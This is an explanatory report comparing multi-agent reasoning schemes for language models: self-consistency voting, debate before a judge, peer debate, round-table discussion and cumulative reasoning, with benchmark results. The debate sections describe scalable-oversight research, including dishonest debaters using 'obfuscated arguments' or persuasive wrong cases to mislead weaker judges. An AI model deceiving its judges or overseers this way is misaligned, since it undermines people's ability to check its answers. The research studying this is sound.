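# Multi-agent reasoning schemes for language models compared: self-consistency, debate, multi-agent debate, round-table discussion and cumulative reasoning

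## What are these schemes, and what must a reader know to compare them?

Multi-agent reasoning schemes are procedures for getting a better answer from a large language model by calling it several times on the same question and combining the results. Five recur in the research literature. In self-consistency, a program draws several independent answers from one model and returns the most common one. In debate before a judge, agents argue for opposing answers and a separate judge decides. In multi-agent debate, agents of equal standing read one another's answers and revise their own. In round-table discussion, different models share their explanations and confidence levels, then take a weighted vote. In cumulative reasoning, a proposer suggests steps, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and a reporter answers from the accepted steps.

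These schemes call a model many times on one question because a single call can go wrong. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) observed that the models of that time had no means of correcting their own errors, so a solution that went wrong rarely recovered. Models since trained to reason at length do revisit earlier steps, but one run can still end in a wrong answer that another run would have avoided. Extra runs help only if something can select the good answer from the bad ones, and the five schemes differ mainly in what makes that selection.

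### Tokens, samples and agents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each call it reads the tokens in its prompt, including the question and instructions, and then generates new ones, one at a time. Both reading and generating take computation. Reading matters more here than in ordinary use because the other agents in a discussion may have to read every answer one agent generates. Total tokens means all tokens read and generated across all calls.

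Before generating each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Random sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable tokens. Sampling is nearly the same as greedy decoding when the temperature is close to zero, and it picks less probable tokens more often as the temperature rises. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.

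In a problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out step by step before its answer. Here it might be "four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, eight dozen are 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6." Suppose that at the first step the model gives "eight dozen" a probability of 0.7 and the mistaken "four dozen" 0.3. Greedy decoding will write "eight dozen" every time, so repeating the call gains nothing. Sampling will write "four dozen" in about three runs out of ten, and those runs will end at 3 cookies each. If the probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would be wrong every time, while sampling would still reach 6 in some runs, though not in most.

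A sample is one complete answer that the model generates independently of any other. An agent is a series of model calls with its own prompt and its own context, which is all the text the model receives before it generates. An agent can use another agent's answer only if the program that runs the scheme copies that answer into the first agent's context.

The agents are usually copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct approaches. Of these approaches, 81.5% used copies of a single model and 27.8% used a mixture of models. The figures overlap because some studies tried both. Copies can still behave differently because sampling is random, or because they receive different role prompts, which are instructions that assign each agent a task, such as checking a step another agent has proposed.

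A round is one turn in which every agent answers or revises. This report counts the independent first answers as round one, but *RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), which introduced the round table, counts them as round zero.

### Five design choices

Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting decisions in any debate set-up, and comparison across studies becomes unreliable when researchers leave those decisions implicit. Five choices are enough to distinguish the schemes compared here: the number of agents, their roles, the number of rounds, what each agent sees of the others' work, and the aggregation rule, which is how the scheme reaches one final answer. The cookie sum shows what each choice does, using the invented answers below.

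Self-consistency might ask five agents the question in one round, with no special roles and no communication between them. If their final answers are 6, 3, 6, 6 and 12, a majority vote returns 6.

In a debate before a judge, the agents have different roles. One debater argues for 6 and the other for 3. Each reads and replies to its opponent's arguments, perhaps by pointing out that a batch holds two dozen cookies rather than one. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. A persuasive case for 3 could therefore win even though a majority vote over many samples would have returned 6.

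Multi-agent debate has no judge. Suppose three agents answer 6, 3 and 6. The program pastes the other two answers, with their reasoning, into each agent's context and asks for an updated response. After reading the others, the agent that wrote 3 may find its mistake, but an agent that wrote 6 may also switch to 3. A majority vote after the last round settles any remaining disagreement. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) mainly used three agents and two rounds.

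Round-table discussion uses different models and weights their votes by confidence. In Chen and colleagues' version, three models each give an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1, all of which go into the next round's prompt. Discussion stops when all agree or after a maximum number of rounds. Suppose that at the end two models answer 3, each with a weight of 0.4 after the program has rescaled the stated confidences, and the third answers 6 with a weight of 0.9. The weighted vote returns 6, because 0.9 is more than the combined 0.8 for 3, whereas a plain majority vote would return 3.

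In cumulative reasoning, the agents share steps instead of whole answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used the same underlying model for all the roles and gave each role its own prompt. The proposer might write that four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, and the verifier accepts this. If the proposer then writes that eight dozen is 80, the verifier rejects the step and later calls do not build on it. Once the accepted steps include the correct total, 96, the reporter can divide it by 16 and answer.

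Published discussion schemes cover fairly little of this space. In the review by Motger and colleagues, 86.1% of approaches passed messages on word for word, and 72.2% let every agent read every other agent's messages. Of the 97 approaches with a formal rule for settling the answer, 46.4% used majority voting, the most common method. The reviewers attributed this uniformity to convention; few researchers had compared the alternatives systematically.

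### Two meanings of "debate"

The word "debate" refers to two different procedures in this literature, and readers who miss this will compare largely unrelated results.

The older meaning of "debate" is argument before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides who has won. The game was meant to help people supervise the training of AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. After training, the agents could answer without debating.

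Du and colleagues used "debate" for a process in which peer agents read one another's solutions and update their own to reach a more accurate answer. The agents have no assigned sides, and there is no winner.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) have an affirmative and a negative debater argue before a judge, with language models in all three roles. The structure is close to that of Irving and colleagues, and the aim is close to that of Du and colleagues. Liang and colleagues call their method "Multi-Agent Debate", or MAD, a name other researchers also apply to peer revision. Chen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the method of Du and colleagues "Debate" and that of Liang and colleagues "Judge". Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) specify in *MADA-RL* that they mean deliberative debate, not adversarial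 debate with a judge.

Not all papers take such care. Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate, and their review covers both procedures. The agents decided collectively in 52.3% of the approaches, and a judge decided in 39.1%. A finding that "multi-agent debate" works or fails may therefore refer to either procedure. Below, "debate before a judge" covers every procedure in which agents argue for opposing answers and a separate judge decides, including that of Liang and colleagues. "Multi-agent debate" means only revision among agents of equal standing.

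### The benchmarks

Researchers test the schemes on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Six recur:

- GSM8K, the source of the cookie sum, contains about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take between two and eight steps. Cobbe and colleagues built it.
- MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, fixed the format of the answers so that a program can mark them by exact match.
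- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 57 subjects that range from elementary mathematics to law.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 fields and up to ten options. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, removed easy and faulty MMLU questions and added others that require more reasoning.
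- StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, give the question in their title as an example: to answer it, a model must work out for itself that it should compare dates.
- FOLIO, from Han and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, has 1,435 logic problems in ordinary language, each with a conclusion to label true, false or unknown.

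All six have short answers that a program can compare, which voting requires. Wang and colleagues noted when they introduced self-consistency that it applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, unless someone supplies another test of whether two answers agree. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer on a yes-or-no question, where two wrong agents always agree, than on a MATH problem, where they can give different wrong answers.

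Models have improved on the benchmarks at different rates. In 2021 a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values set during training) scored 6.9% on MATH. In 2026 Pulici and colleagues measured 69.9% for another model of that size on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. MMLU has become too easy for leading models, according to *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026). When one call already answers nearly every question correctly, no scheme can improve on it much, so a gain measured on GSM8K or MMLU with 2023 models may not carry over to current ones.

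### Why beating a single pass is not enough

Developers often report a model's score from a greedy single pass, meaning one answer from one call with greedy decoding. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, uses greedy decoding for MMLU-Pro. This makes the single pass a convenient baseline for a new scheme. Comparing the two can show whether the scheme does better than asking once, but not whether discussion helped.

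A group differs from a single pass in several ways at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, points out that K agents running for T rounds make roughly K × T calls, where a single pass makes one. Three agents over two rounds make six calls, draw three independent first answers, and read and write more tokens. In the cookie example, a greedy pass might answer 3, while three agents answer 6, 3 and 6 in round one, then 6, 6 and 6 in round two. The group beats the single pass, but a vote after round one would also have returned 6, before any agent had read another's answer, so the exchange did not change the result.

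Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two effects with an identity. In slightly simplified form, let p stand for accuracy, and let "independent" stand for a method in which agents do not communicate but may use as much as the group:

p(group) − p(greedy) = [p(group) − p(independent)] + [p(independent) − p(greedy)]

The first bracket is the effect of coordination, and the second is the effect of extra computation. In a made-up example, a greedy pass scores 70%, an independent vote 78% and a discussion 76%. The discussion's gain of 6 points over the greedy pass consists of 8 points from extra computation and a loss of 2 from coordination. The original identity uses the best possible independent method for the budget, but nobody can observe that directly, so a measured vote stands in for it. The split does not by itself explain what caused the difference.

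A matched-budget comparison estimates the first bracket by letting both methods use the same amount of a named resource. The choice of resource matters because methods matched on one can differ widely on another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, running time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Chen and colleagues gave their self-consistency baseline the same average number of model calls as the round table. This is a fairer test than using a single pass as the baseline, but it does not equalise total tokens, because the input to discussion calls also includes the other agents' explanations.

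A comparison does not always need exactly equal resources. If independent voting does at least as well as a discussion while using no more of the named resource, the discussion has shown no benefit on that resource. The discussion has shown a benefit only if the independent method had at least as much of the resource available and still did worse. A vote over a debate's first-round answers always uses less than the whole debate, so it can provide evidence against the later rounds but cannot establish their worth. A discussion that beats a vote with the same number of tokens might still not beat a single agent that puts those tokens into one longer chain of thought.

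## How does self-consistency sampling work, and when does voting help?

Self-consistency is the simplest of the five schemes and the usual baseline for the other four. In Wang and colleagues' version, every call receives the same prompt, so the reasoning differs only because of random sampling. The program extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most common one. For arithmetic problems, it extracts the first number after "The answer is". The method needs no training or second model, and all the calls can run at once.

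The count ignores the reasoning, and there is a justification for this in probability. A model can reach one answer by many routes. In the cookie problem it might work out that there are 96 cookies and divide by 16, or notice that four people share each batch of 24. If r stands for a reasoning path and a for an answer, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the paths that lead to it:

P(a | question) = Σ P(r, a | question), summed over r

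Suppose each of the two correct routes has a probability of 0.3 and one mistaken route, ending at 3, has 0.35. The most probable answer is 6, with a total of 0.6, even though the most probable single route ends at 3. Counting how often each answer appears among the samples estimates these totals. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability the model had assigned to it, adjusted for length. On GSM8K this scored 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

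The main experiments used 40 samples per question and averaged results over ten runs. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% with a single greedy pass to 74.4%. On StrategyQA, PaLM rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Five or ten samples usually produced most of the gain.

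Those results are from 2022, but small models still gain a good deal from voting. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), going from one sample to 16 raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K from 70.1% to 80.9%, while the generated tokens per question rose from 297 to 4,749. The 7-billion-parameter version started at 90.1% and gained only 3.3 points. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, using about 15 times as many tokens. Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.

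### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the probability that one sample is right. With an odd number n of independent samples, the majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. At p = 0.6, three samples are all right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so three votes give 64.8%. Five give 68.3%. At p = 0.4 the same sum works against the correct answer, and five votes give 31.7%.

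Voting therefore amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reasoning in Token Economies* that, as samples are added, the vote becomes almost certain to be right if p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is above 50%, and almost certain to be wrong if p is below 50%. This happens quickly when p is near 0 or 1 and slowly when it is near one half. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* that when p is 60%, a vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy.

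When there are many possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is more common than each wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) bounds the probability that the vote fails by the sum, over the wrong answers, of exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²), where N is the number of samples, p₁ is the probability of the correct answer and pₖ is that of a wrong one. Each term in this example is exp(−0.1N), so a vote over 60 samples returns the correct answer at least 98% of the time. If there were only two possible answers, a model that is right 40% of the time would almost always produce the wrong answer in a vote of that size.

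Voting can help a model that is right less than 50% of the time if its errors are spread across different wrong answers. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) write p for the chance that a sample is correct and c for the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. They show that, with enough samples, voting helps when p exceeds c/(1 + c). With only two possible answers, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to 33% if half of all errors give the same wrong answer, and to about 14% in the example with six equal wrong answers.

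### Correlated errors

The model generates each sample without seeing the others, so the samples for any one question are independent. Across a whole benchmark, however, their errors are correlated. If one sample is wrong, the question is probably hard for that model, so the next sample is more likely to be wrong too.

A standard correction turns n correlated votes into a smaller number of independent ones. The variance of the average of n independent votes is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one vote. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + ρ(n − 1))/n instead. The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is

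effective votes = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

With ρ = 0.3, ten samples count as about 2.7 independent votes. Drawing more samples can't raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Nguyen and colleagues use the formula in a theory of debate within a fixed token window.

The formula describes how much the average vote varies, which is not enough to determine accuracy. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses a simpler model in which all samples are identical with probability λ and independent otherwise. The gain from voting is then multiplied by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.3 and p = 0.6, the 8.3-point gain from five votes falls to 5.8 points. Any two votes have a correlation of 0.3, so the formula treats an unlimited number of samples as 3.3 independent votes, which would give an accuracy of only about 65%. Under the study's model, unlimited voting would reach 88%. The effective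 number is useful as a reminder that correlated samples add less than independent ones, but it predicts accuracy poorly.

### Why accuracy can fall as votes are added

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that GPT-3.5's accuracy under voting rose and then fell on several benchmarks as the number of calls grew. They ran up to 1,000 calls per question on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 fact-checking questions. They attribute the pattern to benchmarks mixing easy questions, where the model's most common answer is correct, with hard questions, where it is wrong. GPT-3.5 was right in 67% of calls on one easy question. On one hard question it was right in 34% of calls but gave the same wrong answer in 56%, so adding votes made that wrong answer certain to win.

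To see how the two effects combine, suppose each question has two possible answers and, as in one of their settings, 60% of the questions are easy (p = 0.85) and 40% are hard (p = 0.4).

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 70.3% |
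| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The easy questions have nearly finished improving after five votes, while the hard ones go on getting worse. For curves of this shape, Chen, Davis and colleagues derive the best number of votes, where α is the share of easy questions and p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies on easy and hard ones:

K* = 2 log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

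In the example this comes to 5.2, which rounds to five votes. Accuracy can also follow the opposite pattern, dipping before it recovers. With easy questions at 0.65 and hard ones at 0.1, accuracy on the hard questions collapses almost at once, while accuracy on the easy ones improves slowly.

A developer cannot predict from average accuracy how voting will change it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five sets of questions that all have 75% accuracy with one vote but very different accuracy curves as votes are added. If the model has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, five votes raise accuracy to 90%. If it always gets half the questions right and guesses between two answers on the other half, accuracy stays at 75% for any number of votes.

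Newer models show the same pattern. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged whether coding agents' work met a list of criteria. On the one-fifth of criteria that it usually misjudged, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed because the same nine votes determined which criteria were in that group, but the total score also rose and then fell as votes were added.

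Voting can raise a model's average accuracy even when it makes the model less likely to answer most questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Many of the losses matter little in practice. For example, a question counts as harmed if the model answers it correctly once in fifty tries and voting reduces that chance to zero. Both models also scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

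### Shared mistakes and answers that cannot be counted

Wang and colleagues expected wrong reasoning to lead to different answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. For example, if four of six wrong samples answer 3 and two answer 12, then 14 of the 30 ordered pairs match, a chance of 0.47. Althoubi used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which let users switch long reasoning on or off without changing the model. Switching it on raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger.

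Models that reason at length make fewer mistakes, but they repeat the same ones across samples. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors for models both with and without reasoning. But agreement is now a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. In Bahuguna's tests, even where the samples agreed most, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

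A plain count also fails on essays and computer programs, because two correct ones are rarely identical and so each would get one vote. An outside test, where one exists, can replace the count. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, sampled programs for 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and counted a problem as solved if the site's automatic judge accepted any attempt. If each attempt independently has probability p of being correct, the chance of success after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.1, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 88% of the time, even if the correct program is never the most common. Loo's use of a second model to compare answers also avoids the problem, but it makes the result depend on that model's judgement.

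### Weighted votes and early stopping

Researchers have tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to samples in which the model is more confident. In the best version that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, the program asks the model whether its own answer is correct and records the probability it assigns to "yes". It then rescales these probabilities within each question and adds them up for each answer. Across nine models and four benchmarks, ten weighted samples matched the accuracy of 18.6 unweighted ones on average, a 46% reduction. With equal numbers of samples, weighting raised accuracy by only about 1% in relative terms.

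The scores have to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, not just easy questions from hard ones. A model that gave 0.95 to every answer on easy questions and 0.05 to every answer on hard ones could be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't change the result of any vote. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the best method of Taubenfeld and colleagues scored the right one higher 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

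Later tests of weighted voting are less encouraging. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes had the same outcome in 98.5% of cases. The benchmarks had between 83 and 500 questions, too few to detect a gain of a fraction of a point, so these results conflict less with the earlier study than they seem to. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a plain vote over 16 samples scored 78.59% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and a vote weighted by confidence scored 79.05%. Always picking a correct sample where one existed would have scored 87.19%, so weighting gained 0.46 points out of a possible 8.6.

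In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) discard the less confident samples before voting. With 512 samples from GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a plain vote scored 97.0% and a weighted vote among the most confident tenth scored 99.9%. That difference is less than one problem, since the set has only 30. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered that model's score from 92.9% to 88.9%, though it raised a smaller model's from 69.6% to 83.9%. The method reduces the number of generated tokens more reliably than it improves accuracy. One version abandons a sample once its confidence drops and stops sampling when 95% of the weighted vote agrees. It cut generated tokens by 43% to 85% on four competitions, with accuracy at worst about a point below the plain vote.

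*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) weights votes by the model's behaviour instead of its stated or measured confidence. The program cuts a chain of thought partway, lets the model finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that recur. This can let a correct minority answer win the vote, provided correct answers recur more often than wrong ones, but the extra completions use more tokens.

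Other methods keep the plain vote count and only change when sampling stops. Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 rule that *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) builds on, uses the votes for the two leading answers, v₁ and v₂, to estimate the probability that the leader would stay ahead under unlimited sampling. The estimate comes from a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Three unanimous samples give 93.75% and four give 96.9%, so a 95% threshold stops sampling after four. Loo reports that the rule cut sampling by up to 7.9 times in the original tests, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a simpler rule that stops when all the answers in a recent window agree.

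Stopping early reduces the number of samples drawn but doesn't correct mistakes that the samples share. Bahuguna's version accepted the leading answer if at least three quarters of the first eight samples agreed on it, and otherwise drew 64. It scored within 0.2 points of the full vote for both models, using 63% and 71% of the samples.

A program can also skip the vote when the greedy answer seems reliable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, using two models of at most about a billion parameters, each at full and reduced numerical precision. Five votes beat the greedy pass in seven of eight settings, by 1.5 to 7 points, and lost by 3 points (six of 200 questions) in the eighth. Voting turned a correct greedy answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions, and in most of these cases the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. They cut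 computation by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy by voting only when signals such as the model's confidence in its greedy answer suggested a benefit. Because the models gave so few correct answers, the share of accuracy kept could be as low as 76%.

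## How does debate before a judge work?

Voting cannot correct a mistake that most samples share. A judge who weighs arguments instead of counting answers can choose a correct answer that the model rarely gives, but can also be persuaded to choose a wrong one.

### A game for judges who know less than the debaters

Irving and colleagues designed debate to help the judge, not to make the debaters more accurate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth, because a capable opponent would expose its lies.

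For example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each agent has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case, the judge only has to settle the point on which the argument ends and does not have to compare the beaches and the weather.

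The same narrowing lets a judge check a calculation that is too long to follow. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. The debater must also give a count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect debaters and enough turns, a judge limited to fast computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

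The proof assumes that the opponent can always find the false half. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater could exploit this assumption with an "obfuscated argument", a chain of steps in which the opponent can only guess which step is false. The opponent might know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge a specific error. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) gives a partial answer to this problem by suggesting that debate could still be useful if it leaves some questions unresolved, provided that judges recognise when they are unsure.

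Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs that could see the whole image each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers gave the liar the win if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge. In that version, the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

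### Debate as a way to raise accuracy

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* uses debate to get a better answer to the question itself. Liang and colleagues designed the method to address what they call "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has settled on an answer tends to repeat it when asked to review its own work, even if the answer is wrong.

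An affirmative debater answers first. A negative debater, prompted to disagree, then gives its own answer with reasons. After each round, the judge either picks a solution, which ends the debate, or lets the debaters continue. If three rounds pass without a decision, the judge must extract a final answer from the transcript.

In one of the questions, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3, and the debaters must find her average speed. The affirmative debater averages the two speeds and answers 2. The negative debater objects that this ignores distance, and eventually works out that a hill of length d metres takes d seconds to climb and d/3 to descend. Alice therefore walks 2d metres in 4d/3 seconds, an average of 1.5 metres per second. The judge accepts this answer.

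On 200 such puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% when it answered directly, 28.0% with a chain of thought, 27.5% when it reviewed its own answer, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% on its own. Debate answered 15 more questions correctly than self-consistency. It generated 2.46 times as many tokens as a single chain of thought, but the token comparison omits self-consistency, so the result does not show that debate is better when both methods use the same number of tokens. On GSM8K, debate's gain over a chain of thought was smaller, from 70.2% to 73.8%.

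Liang and colleagues also tested Chinese sentences whose literal translation into English is wrong. For sentences with an ambiguous word, professional translators rated GPT-3.5-Turbo's translations 3.14 out of 5 without debate and 3.78 with it, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4. Debate reduced the share of translations that defied common sense from 29.0% with self-review to 24.8%. A third measure, the difference in wording between two candidate translations, rose from 19.3 to 49.7. This increase is weaker evidence that debate cures degeneration of thought, because the debate figure compares the two sides' translations and the prompt told one side to disagree.

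The default prompt told the debaters that they need not fully agree, since the objective was to find the correct answer. A stricter prompt required them to disagree on every point, which they did 98.8% of the time, and the translations got worse. Most debates ended after one round, and forcing them to continue also lowered translation quality. Adding a third debater reduced the human rating from 3.69 to 3.58, and adding a fourth reduced it to 3.49, apparently because the models lost track of the longer transcripts.

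### When the debaters hold text the judge lacks

Later experiments returned to debate's original aim, which was to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. In early tests, one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about a story they could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found a benefit with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

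Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got the method to work with language models. They took questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts, and gave the debaters a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens that the judge could not see. Each debater had to defend one of two answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model, which also could not see the story, rated most convincing.

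The main baseline was consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions the model. The model argues for the wrong answer half the time. In another baseline, judges answered without help.

| Help the judge receives | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge that knew nothing about the story and one that could read all of it. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges and 47 questions.

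Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. Half of the consultants defend the wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%. But as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, consultancy resembles ordinary use of a language model, where a person usually hears from one model and has to decide whether to accept its answer.

Much of the benefit in Khan and colleagues' experiment came from the quotations. Model judges did best when they saw only quotations, worse when they saw quotations with arguments, and worst when they saw only arguments. The arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more chances to mislead the judge. In two thirds of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often when the story contained one that would have settled the question. The experiment therefore shows that opposing debaters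 can find evidence for a judge who lacks it, but it reveals less about whether a judge can follow an argument beyond its own ability.

### When everyone sees the same question

Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which the debaters and judge all had the same information. GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten benchmarks, including MMLU. Debate did worse than the best single-model method on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Debate also did not help on tasks such as MMLU when GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2. A judge that sees the whole question can ignore the debaters and rely on its own knowledge. The debaters were also poor at defending false answers and often conceded, because their training had encouraged honesty.

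Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two conditions on a larger scale, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge and debaters had the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

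When the text was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and answering without help for every judge except Gemma, the weakest. Giving the judge the text worked even better. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate again beat consultancy, but its advantage over asking the judge directly nearly disappeared. GPT-3.5 improved slightly with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The Gemini 1.5 Pro result is the most relevant to using debate to raise accuracy, because the judge and the debaters were the same model. Reducing the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

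Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often overlooking a flaw that the honest debater had pointed out. In six of the 12 debates on common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that favoured its answer.

### Persuasive errors and biased judges

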